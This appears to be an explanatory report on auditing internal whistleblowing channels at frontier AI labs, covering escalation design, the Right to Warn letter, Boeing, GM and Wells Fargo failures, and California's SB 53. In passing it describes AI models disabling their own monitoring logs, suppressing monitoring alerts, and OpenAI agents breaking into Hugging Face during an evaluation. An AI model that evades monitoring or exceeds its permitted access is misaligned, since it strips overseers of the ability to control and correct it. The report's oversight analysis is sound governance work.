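# Auditing internal speak-up channels for safety concerns at AI labs

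## What speak-up channels do when ordinary incident escalation fails

A speak-up channel lets staff raise a concern inside their company, by name or anonymously, without going through the normal reporting line. Banks and manufacturers have long run such channels for fraud and misconduct. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now run them too. Their staff may report that a model is unsafe to release, that a test was too weak to detect a dangerous capability, or that managers have played down an incident. An audit of the channel compares how the company handles these reports with what the law and its own policies require.

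The Chartered IIA, the British professional body for internal auditors, describes speaking up (or whistleblowing) as going "outside the normal management channels" to report suspected wrongdoing, and adds that people often try those channels first. An auditor therefore has to know how ordinary incident escalation works to judge a speak-up channel.

### Two routes for one concern

Suppose an engineer testing a model a few weeks before release notices that it sometimes switches off the logging the lab uses to monitor it. In ordinary incident escalation, she files a ticket or tells her manager. Someone triages the report, deciding what kind of problem it is, how urgent it is and who handles it. An incident owner then tries to reproduce the behaviour and proposes a fix or a delay. If the finding looks serious, the owner brings it to a safety committee, which takes the most serious matters to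 the board of directors.

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee is near the top of this route. OpenAI (2025) described it as overseeing major model releases, with authority to delay one until the company has resolved the safety concerns. That authority makes the committee a decision-maker for an auditor's purposes, meaning a person or body that can stop, delay or change the training, testing or release at issue. People lower down the route can only pass a concern on or hold it back.

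Anyone handling an engineer's incident report may hold it up, not necessarily in bad faith. The person on triage may rate the ticket too low, the incident owner may have a deadline, or the committee may not meet until after the launch. The engineer can then use the speak-up channel to bypass the manager or committee that has not acted. She may phone a hotline, often answered by an outside contractor, fill in a web form, or talk to a designated officer, usually someone in compliance or legal. Her report should end up in a case management system, a database in which staff record each report, assign it, document the investigation and close it. Many of these systems give the reporter a case number and a mailbox, so that an investigator can question her even if she is anonymous.

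OpenAI's channel has most of these parts. According to OpenAI (2026), the company introduced a 24-hour Integrity Line in April 2024 for employees who would rather not go to their manager, HR, Compliance or Legal. The company's Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of potential violations, and it may share "certain issues" with the board's Audit Committee.

A report to a speak-up channel differs from informal talk because it creates a case record, with a date of receipt, an owner and a decision that an auditor can look up later. After an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned in September 2026, staff at several companies shared worries in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and some urged top executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Such conversations may well change minds,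 but they don't necessarily leave a record that an auditor could check.

### Who runs the routes and who tests them

Auditors usually divide these responsibilities using the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, reissued in July 2026. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the first line is the managers who own the risks and run the controls day to day. The second is specialist functions, such as compliance and risk management, that monitor and challenge those managers. The third is internal audit, which tests the work of both and reports to the board but makes no management decisions.

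In a lab, research and engineering managers would typically run incident escalation, while compliance or legal would run the speak-up channel. The Chartered IIA makes executives responsible for operating the channel and the board accountable for whether it works. It also says that internal auditors who help run a channel cannot give the board assurance about it. According to The IIA's *Statements of Position* page, not every organisation has to have internal auditors. A young company may have none, in which case its board needs to find someone else to test the channel.

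### Why the backstop has to stand apart

A speak-up channel serves as a backstop when it carries concerns that incident escalation has missed, delayed or suppressed. Its worth therefore depends on how it performs with exactly those concerns, and not with reports in general. In symbols:

P(both routes fail) = P(escalation fails) × P(channel fails, given that escalation has failed)

Suppose escalation loses one serious concern in ten, and the channel independently loses one in ten. Both would then lose the same concern one time in a hundred. But if the same person decides to drop concerns in both routes, the channel is almost certain to lose any concern that escalation loses, and the company loses about one in ten, as though it had no channel. The channel could still have a good overall record, because most of its cases may be expense fraud and harassment complaints that person never handled.

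A speak-up channel can fail alongside ordinary incident escalation if the two share people, systems or severity thresholds. Shared people are the most obvious problem, but shared systems can do the same damage. If the channel's web form writes to a ticketing tool in which the incident owner has administrator rights, the owner can read the report, reclassify it or close it. Shared thresholds are harder to spot. A lab that escalates only incidents above a certain severity score, and then sorts speak-up reports by the score already on file, will discard an underrated incident twice. The engineer may be reporting that the score itself is wrong, so someone has to score the incident again from scratch.

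Completely separating the speak-up channel from ordinary escalation is not a sensible aim, because a compliance officer cannot judge alone whether a model that disables its logging is dangerous, and the people who can tend to work in the teams that made the original decision. The lab can bring in an expert who had no part in that decision and have someone else who was also not involved make the ruling.

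A speak-up channel can fail to be separate from ordinary escalation even when its records look sound. In an invented case, the head of research at a lab called Larkfield chairs the safety committee and is also responsible for the launch date. An engineer's finding reaches the committee, and he rules that it is an artefact of the test. She then files an anonymous report through the web form. The compliance officer, who has no technical staff, labels it "model safety", and the case management system sends every case with that label to the head of research for assessment. He writes that the committee has already reviewed the matter, and the officer closes the case on the fifth day. The file contains a prompt acknowledgement, an expert opinion and a reasoned closure, but both channels led to the same executive.

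### The Right to Warn letter

Current and former lab employees made their own case for a more independent route in June 2024. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) called on AI companies to adopt four principles on how they treat staff who raise concerns about risk. Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

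The signatories argued that AI companies hold non-public information about what their systems can do and how good their safeguards are, and had only weak duties to share some of it with governments. In their view, this left employees among the few people able to hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the company itself. They thought ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer who thinks a lab's model test is too weak has no violation to report if no law prescribes how the lab must test.

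The legal point holds up. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* confirms that California's general whistleblower statute does not protect people who disclose serious risks to public safety where nobody has broken an existing law. It adds that companies can neutralise such statutes with broad nondisclosure agreements unless the statute makes those agreements unenforceable. (California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI from 2025, has since added protections for some lab employees.)

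The four principles, in short, are these:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, or retaliate by withholding vested economic benefits such as equity.
2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can take concerns about risk to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
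3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns with the public as well, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the signatories, described what he wanted from the anonymous process. He imagined a company where each report goes at the same time to every board member, to a regulator if the matter falls within its remit, and to a technically qualified person at a government body with no regulatory power. He contrasted this with a phone line to a single director who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing concern quiet. That line would be internal, confidential and connected to the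 board, but it would still be a poor backstop because one person could block every report.

"Verifiably" is the demanding word in the principle. It means that before the engineer writes anything, she or someone she trusts can check that nobody will look up the sender, instead of relying on the company's promise. The signatories set no technical test, but Saunders says the purpose is to let people get a concern addressed without having to trust the company to handle it alone. On that reading, a web form that requires her work login fails, whatever the policy promises, because the login can tie the report to her. A form on an outside provider's server comes much closer if she can open it on her own phone and an independent specialist has examined what it logs. Even then, the content of her report may identify her. If only four people saw the logging result, the company can narrow the sender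 down to those four, even if the form has no technical flaws.

An internal channel can meet some of this request. It can deliver a report to every director at once and accept reports from former employees if it does not require a company account, and the company can let outsiders test its anonymity. But it cannot by itself put a concern before a regulator or an independent body. If the company forwarded reports to them, its own staff would choose what to forward and when, and Saunders proposed simultaneous delivery so that nobody inside could make that choice. An auditor may find that a channel works well internally and still have to record that it falls short of what the signatories wanted.

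Disclosure outside the company remains in dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. A spokesperson said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the firings as a sign of the risks of self-policing. OpenAI identified neither the information nor the organisation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers were passing on the kind of safety concern described in the letter.

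### How the companies responded

OpenAI answered the letter on the day it appeared. In a statement printed in Android Authority's *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024), the company said employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline and the Safety and Security Committee. It also said it had released former employees from non-disparagement agreements, and warned that open discussion must not put the security of its technology at risk. Google DeepMind did not reply to TIME's request for comment for *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public*.

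The two avenues were less separate from management than the statement might suggest. OpenAI had formed the committee only a week earlier, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). The other members were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. An employee complaining about a decision by any of these people would have found that person on the committee. This is uncomfortably close to Larkfield, although the committee made its recommendations to the full board and nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone blocked a concern. Altman left the committee that September, and it gained the authority to delay launches, where before it could only make recommendations (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*).

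Some lab employees thought the letter was a mistake. *OpenAI #8*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes at length Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who objected that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement, and that product teams would stop inviting them into sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing that she might delay the launch. She also mentioned that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Achiam's objection is strong against the fourth principle, and Mowshowitz, who found the first three uncontroversial, agreed that the fourth went too far. The objection is much weaker against an anonymous route to the board, which discloses nothing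 outside the company.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it before going public. But outsiders are badly placed to judge whether a process is adequate. AIWI's case study of the letter, *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, quotes another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, who said in response to OpenAI's statement that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously the company took its safety commitments.

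OpenAI had a hotline in June 2024, but the existence of a channel shows little about whether it works. An auditor also has to check whether a serious concern would reach someone able to act on it, in time and with its substance intact. A report can go to a compliance officer who has no power over the release, or reach the board a month after the launch. It can also reach the right director in time, but only as one line in a quarterly summary that reads "employee disagreement over test methods".

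## Where warnings have stopped before reaching people who could act

An audit of a speak-up channel starts with a risk assessment, a reasoned list of the places where the channel is most likely to lose a serious concern. Past failures are useful for making this list because investigators often get access to internal files after a disaster and can work out who knew what, and when. Few incidents at AI labs have left such a detailed public record, so the evidence comes mostly from the aircraft, car and banking industries.

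### Boeing's missing link to the board

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software that relied on a single sensor pushed the nose down. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf, and the judge let their main claim go ahead (Zurn, 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). At that stage, she had to accept the shareholders' specific allegations as true. The parties later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, so no trial tested the allegations.

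In summer 2018 a longtime manager and engineer at Boeing's 737 plant in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 programme about safety and admitted being hesitant to put family on a Boeing aircraft. At a meeting, the engineer said they had seen military operations shut down for far less. The programme head replied that the military isn't a profit-making organisation, and the engineer retired soon afterwards. Other employees complained about dangerous production pressure before and after the first crash. Some complaints reached senior management, but none reached the board of directors.

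At Boeing, warnings stopped at the Safety Review Board, the company's main internal process for safety reports. It consisted of mid-level managers and had no reporting line to the directors. No committee of directors reviewed whistleblower complaints about product safety either. The Audit Committee handled risk and compliance, but its charter did not mention aircraft safety.

The directors did receive some figures from the ethics programme. An update from December 2018, seven weeks after the first crash, charted substantiated cases in eight categories, including "Safety, Health & Environmental", sexual harassment and misuse of company time. A warning still under investigation would not have appeared in the chart. Zurn found no meaningful information about the safety of the 737 MAX in the committee's material. An auditor who checked only whether the board regularly received hotline statistics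 that included safety might have passed Boeing that month.

Zurn assessed the directors under the duty of oversight, which Delaware courts trace to the 1996 case *Caremark*. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore it. Shareholders have to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duties, not just that they were careless, so Zurn and other Delaware judges describe the claim as extremely hard to win.

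A later case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, made it somewhat easier. An ice cream maker had sold products contaminated with listeria, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that a board must be more rigorous about a risk that is "mission critical" to the business. Zurn put aircraft safety in the same class. She relied on the facts that Boeing's board had no safety committee, did not regularly discuss safety, and learned only what the chief executive chose to tell it. Boeing's compliance with aviation rules did not protect the directors, since a company can satisfy its regulator while its board hears nothing about safety.

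The same reasoning could plausibly cover model safety at a lab incorporated in Delaware. This isn't certain, because Zurn also noted that outside regulators already governed aircraft safety, and much less regulation governs how labs test their models.

Boeing's board created a safety organisation in September 2019, eleven months after the first crash, whose duties included investigating anonymous safety concerns and cases of undue pressure. Zurn described it as the company's first reporting line for bringing employee complaints to the board.

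### Concerns that stayed with the manager

A reporting line to the board helps only if people use it to raise concerns. In 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, convened an expert panel that Congress had required after the crashes. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews. It published 27 findings in 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

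Boeing had by then run a reporting programme called Speak Up for about five years, and its policy listed it as a preferred way to report concerns. Employees told the panel that they distrusted Speak Up's anonymity and were unsure which of several reporting systems to use. Most preferred to tell their manager. But managers did not consistently enter what they heard into Boeing's safety management system, and the panel could not verify that anyone tracked and resolved those concerns.

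The missing evidence does not prove that managers dropped the concerns, and some may have fixed the problems promptly. But without that evidence, neither the company nor its auditor can tell which concerns were handled and which were forgotten. The channel's statistics are also hard to interpret, because a small number of Speak Up reports might mean that little was wrong or that people were raising important concerns with their managers instead.

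The panel found two further weaknesses that could cause warnings to be lost. Managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also be responsible for investigations, so a manager might investigate a report from within their own reporting chain. The panel recommended a more autonomous process. Boeing also did not consistently tell reporters the outcome of their reports. This matters because the reporter is often the only person outside the investigation who would notice that a case had been closed because of a misunderstanding.

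An AI lab is likely to have the same gap in its records if researchers take their doubts about an evaluation to a team lead first.

### General Motors and the wrong label

General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. If the key slipped to the accessory position while the car was moving, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy. The company took about a decade to recall the cars, deciding to do so on 31 January 2014. It then hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents.

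Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told a Senate subcommittee that GM engineers knew about the stalling from the start of production but did not consider it a safety issue. Those who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the ignition's accessory position disabled the airbags. Because they had not classed the fault as a safety defect, GM's committees debated whether each possible fix was worth its cost. In November 2004 engineers took solutions to two committees, but nothing came of it, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*.

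At least one GM committee included engineers who worked on different vehicle systems so that they would recognise when a problem in one system affected another (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). Yet GM's staff did not connect the ignition switch to the airbag failures for years, although people outside the company had done so by 2007.

Other records made the error harder to find. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that product investigators removed the word "stall" from a bulletin, and that some staff confirmed a concern that such language might attract the road safety regulator. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the original switch authorised a stronger one without changing its part number. Investigators then spent years trying to explain why accident data differed so sharply before and after the 2008 model year,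 when the switch appeared to be the same. They learned why in 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart, and GM took another ten months to order the recall.

GM's lawyers also began to see accidents and claims relating to the switch in early 2006, and they sat on the committees that decided whether to settle such cases, according to ACC Docket. By 2011 outside counsel had warned GM that it might face punitive damages for failing to deal with the problem for so long, but the investigation still made little progress. *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle* (Huddleston, 2014) reports that GM's directors saw no internal reports on the switches, but this claim rests on a single anonymous source cited by the Wall Street Journal.

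Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said that Valukas had found no conspiracy to cover up the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety against cost. The company's statement, which the Center for Auto Safety published, also announced a programme called Speak Up for Safety. Some employees had told investigators that they feared retaliation, and the programme may well have helped people like them to raise concerns. It is less clear that it would have caught the Cobalt fault, because an engineer who thinks a stalling car is an inconvenience would not see a safety concern to report.

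An auditor who sampled only cases filed under "safety" would have missed the Cobalt file. The equivalent in a lab might be a ticket about a model that switches off its logging, filed as an infrastructure bug and closed because restarting the logger fixed it. The sample therefore has to include closed tickets from categories such as reliability and data quality, and someone with technical knowledge has to read the reporter's description rather than rely on the label.

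### Wells Fargo's separate cases

Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney. In April 2017, its independent directors published their own inquiry, the *Sales Practices Investigation Report*.

Unlike Boeing's managers, the bank's staff had recorded a great deal. Complaints and allegations went to human resources, internal investigators and the legal department, and many ended in dismissal. The independent directors concluded that these departments handled each complaint or lawsuit separately. Looking at the cases together might have shown that the sales targets themselves were causing the misconduct.

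The board therefore had a poor idea of the scale. In May 2015 management told its Risk Committee that the bank had dismissed 230 people. The directors learned only through the 2016 settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations over roughly five years. They had an interest in blaming management for their own ignorance, so their account of who misled whom deserves some caution. An auditor can check the figures more easily, by counting the dismissals in personnel records and comparing the total with the board papers.

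Labs handle far fewer cases, but they could miss a pattern in the same way. Suppose that over six months, four people on different teams report that they had too little time to test a model before launch. A case handler could reasonably close each report as a scheduling dispute. Together, the four reports would suggest that the lab was setting release dates without regard to testing, which is a matter for the board.

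### GPT-4 in India

The best-known lost warning at an AI lab concerns a test of GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review new models before they reached the public. In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Right to Warn letter, told the New York Times that the test had used GPT-4 without the board's approval (Kevin Roose, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, 2024). Microsoft first denied that the test involved GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that small tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

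In *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Wall Street Journal, 2025), Keach Hagey reported that OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval when an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting. According to Hagey, neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it during the meeting.

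Her account rests on interviews, and people who were there may remember it differently. If it is right, a director heard the warning because an employee happened to meet that director and was willing to speak. The formal route failed when executives decided what to tell the board. A speak-up channel would have helped only if it reached the directors without going through those executives. The lab could also have sent the board an automatic notice whenever a model reached outside users without a recorded approval, so that the warning didn't depend on anyone's candour.

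### What the public cases leave out

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a more recent case in which an auditor could look for lost warnings. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform during a cyber evaluation on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The dates suggest that detection was slow, but they don't show whether anyone at OpenAI had doubted the isolation of the test environment beforehand. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but evidence about the agents cannot by itself establish what employees had said. An auditor would need OpenAI's tickets, design reviews and speak-up cases from before 11 July.

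The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has collected cases of people who raised concerns about AI companies and found that most of them raised the concern internally first. This suggests that in most of these cases, the companies had a chance to act through their internal channels.

The collection cannot show how often the channels fail, however, because a warning that a company handles well rarely becomes public. Suppose 100 employees raise concerns internally and the lab deals properly with 90. Of the ten it fails, five go public, and one other person goes public without trying the internal route. An outsider sees six cases, and in five of them (83%) the person tried internally first. If the lab instead fails 40 of the 100 and half of those go public, the outsider sees 21 cases, 20 of them (95%) raised internally first. The failure rate is four times as high, but in both cases the outsider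 would find that most people raised their concerns internally first.

Warnings are also missing from the public record because some people stay quiet after their concerns go unaddressed. They may have seen colleagues lose their jobs.

The industrial cases have a selection problem of their own. Investigators studied Boeing's complaints because two aircraft had crashed, and they read the Renton engineer's letter knowing how the story ended. The manager who received it did not have that advantage, and may have had other alarming letters about problems that came to nothing. Disasters are therefore a good guide to the ways in which a company can lose a warning, and a poor guide to how often it happens. For frequency, an auditor has to go to the company's own records, where each failure tends to leave a different trace:

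| Point of failure | Where it occurred | Evidence in company records |
|---|---|---|
| A manager hears the concern and does not log it | Boeing, in the 2024 panel's findings | Staff describe concerns in interviews or chat messages that match no ticket or case |
| Staff label a hazard as a quality or cost problem | General Motors, 2004–05 | Tickets outside the safety category that describe dangerous behaviour; committee minutes that discuss only cost |
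| Someone softens the wording or changes a component without recording it | General Motors, including the 2006 switch change | Drafts from which words such as "stall" disappear; one version number covering two different components or models |
| The legal department holds a warning that safety staff never act on | General Motors, by 2011 | Letters from outside counsel with no later entry in the safety file |
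| The investigator belongs to the reporter's own management chain | Boeing, as a risk the 2024 panel identified | Case assignments that overlap with the organisation chart for the same date |
| Handlers close related reports one at a time | Wells Fargo, before 2016 | Several closed cases about one team or practice, with no analysis linking them |
| Management gives the board too low a figure | Wells Fargo, May 2015 | Totals in case or personnel data that exceed those in the board papers |
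| The reporting process ends below the board | Boeing, before 2019 | Complaints whose last recipient is an executive; committee charters and board minutes that omit product safety |
| Executives do not tell the board about a skipped approval | OpenAI and Microsoft, 2022 | Deployment logs that show outside use before the approval date; board papers that omit it |

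## Set the legal criteria: what California's frontier AI law and other laws require

An auditor can treat the traces of lost warnings in company records as findings only by comparing them with a requirement. For frontier labs, the most specific legal requirements are in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the act covers what developers must publish or report to the state. Its rules on employees who raise concerns are in section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces in full. An auditor should work from that text because some law firm summaries differ from it in ways that would change an audit's result.

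### Which labs the law covers

Under Section 1107.1, no frontier developer may stop employees from disclosing certain dangers or punish them for doing so, but only a large frontier developer must run an anonymous reporting channel. An alert in the National Law Review wrongly extends the channel requirement to all frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A lab that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a base model and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including that of its parent company and other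 affiliates.

Outsiders can't easily tell which labs qualify because companies seldom publish their training compute. On 26 January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. A month earlier, the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the act. METR (2026) names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as developers bound by the US state laws and the EU's AI Act, but doesn't specify which law binds which company. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the act, still listed the choice of companies as a decision California had to make.

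OpenAI qualifies as a large frontier developer on public evidence, and Google and Anthropic very probably do. xAI's status depends on its affiliates' revenue. An internal auditor can determine a lab's status from its training logs and accounts. A lab that has published a safety framework expressly to comply with SB 53 has accepted that it is a large frontier developer, because the act requires frameworks only from such developers.

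### Which employees have protection

Section 1107.1 protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
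- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last item closely resembles the case of the engineer whose model switches off its logging. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported a similar case in early October 2026, in which agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether such a finding is a critical safety incident depends on whether the model deceived anyone and how much it raised the risk of catastrophe. The engineer would be a covered employee on almost any reading, since her job is to assess such risks.

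It is less clear which other staff the law covers. LawAI notes that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent unauthorised access to weights. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or even only those members who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects that a court may have to decide. An auditor should ask the lab for its list of covered employees and the reasoning behind it. Without a list, the lab can hardly show that it has told all of them about their rights.

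The section doesn't protect contractors, although labs often hire them to evaluate models or to attack them in search of weaknesses. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as all employees. The San Francisco Public Press compared versions of the bill and found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed contractors, board members and officers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended limiting who was covered. He said that if too many people had these protections, more people might use them unfairly against the companies, which were also worried about trade secrets. These concerns are a reason to be careful about disclosures outside the company, but a weak reason to keep contractors from using an internal channel. Nothing in SB 53 stops a lab from opening its channel to them.

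### Which dangers count

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

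- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

Many serious dangers don't meet this definition. A model that gives bad medical advice might kill hundreds of people one at a time, but their deaths would not arise from a single incident. A cyberattack isn't autonomous if a criminal directs the model, however large the attack is. LawAI says the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths, and worries that employees will stay silent because nobody can calculate how many deaths a new kind of model might cause. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

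The text of SB 53 doesn't support the San Francisco Public Press's stronger claim that the act fails to protect employees who speak up before harm occurs. Three of the four types of critical safety incident require actual harm, but the act uses that list to define who is a covered employee. A covered employee may report a danger arising from a foreseeable risk without waiting for harm to occur.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. An employee who had warned in June that the test environment was leaking might still have been protected if she had reasonable cause to believe that an autonomous attack could cause damage on the scale the act requires, even though the actual attack did not cause that much damage.

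SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently in its two halves. The Business and Professions Code definition covers only frontier models, those above the computing threshold, while the Labor Code definition covers any foundation model that a frontier developer builds, stores or uses. An intake form that used the Business and Professions Code definition would wrongly exclude a report about a small model that helps with pathogens.

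A concern that doesn't involve catastrophic risk may still be reportable as a violation of SB 53. The act requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose Larkfield's framework promises that two independent reviewers will check every dangerous-capability test, and a manager drops one reviewer to save a week. An employee who reports this doesn't have to show that anyone could die. She also doesn't have to be a covered employee, because section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate it. The auditor therefore needs the framework to judge whether the channel's staff classified a report correctly.

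### Gag clauses and notices

Clause (a) of section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer from adopting or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing these dangers or violations to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. It also forbids retaliation for such disclosures. Clause (b) bans contracts that block a disclosure protected by section 1102.5, and clause (c) lets covered employees use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

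An auditor checking compliance with these clauses has to read severance agreements, equity documents, confidentiality policies and the reporting portal's terms of use as well as the standard employment contract, because any of them can restrict what staff disclose. A rule that staff need the legal department's permission before they contact the Attorney General would very likely breach clause (a). A ban on giving confidential information to journalists would not, because the press is not among the recipients the clause lists.

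The list of recipients may also leave out the people who run the speak-up channel. A hotline operator who works for an outside company has no authority over the employee and is not a covered employee, and the same may be true of a compliance officer. On a strict reading, an employee who reported a catastrophic risk to either of them, with no violation of law involved, might not have told anyone on the list. LawAI reads the act as prohibiting retaliation against people entitled to use the internal channel, and a court might well agree. But a lab can easily remove the doubt by making the officers who receive these reports formally responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

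Clause (d) requires the lab to give clear notice of employees' rights in one of two ways. It can keep a notice posted in every workplace, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Or it can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they all acknowledge it. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) presents the annual notice as required in addition to the posting. An auditor who followed this summary would wrongly report a breach at a lab that had fully complied through the first option.

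### The anonymous process

Clause (e) requires a large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The employee may use it if she believes in good faith that her information indicates such a danger or violation. Protection from retaliation under clause (a) is harder to obtain because she must have reasonable cause for that belief.

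Suppose an engineer hears from a colleague that a model has given usable instructions for growing a pathogen. She hasn't seen the transcript, but she sincerely believes the colleague, which is enough for her to use the channel, and she reports it. If the company then works out who she is and demotes her, a court would ask whether a second-hand account gave her reasonable cause. If it did not, she has no claim under clause (a), as LawAI notes, even though she used the channel as the law allows. An intake form that requires documents or "reasonable grounds" is therefore stricter than the statute. A company notice that says the law protects every good-faith report overstates employees' protection, unless the company has added that protection itself.

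The lab must send the reporter a monthly update on the status of its investigation and on what it has done in response. If the reporter is anonymous, the lab needs a case mailbox to do this. An auditor should measure every interval between updates, because an average can hide long gaps. If a case is open for 120 days and the lab sends four updates, the average is one every 30 days, even if the lab sent all four in the final week.

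The lab must also share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors at least once each quarter. Greenberg Traurig writes that the lab must share "summaries" of them, but a summary can leave out the substance of a warning. SB 53 uses "summary" elsewhere, for example when it requires developers to send the state a summary of their risk assessments, but not in clause (e). This suggests that directors should receive what the reporter wrote and what the company did about it. Because the original wording may identify the reporter, the lab could remove names and other identifying details. This would preserve the technical content, and an auditor could compare the redacted version with the original.

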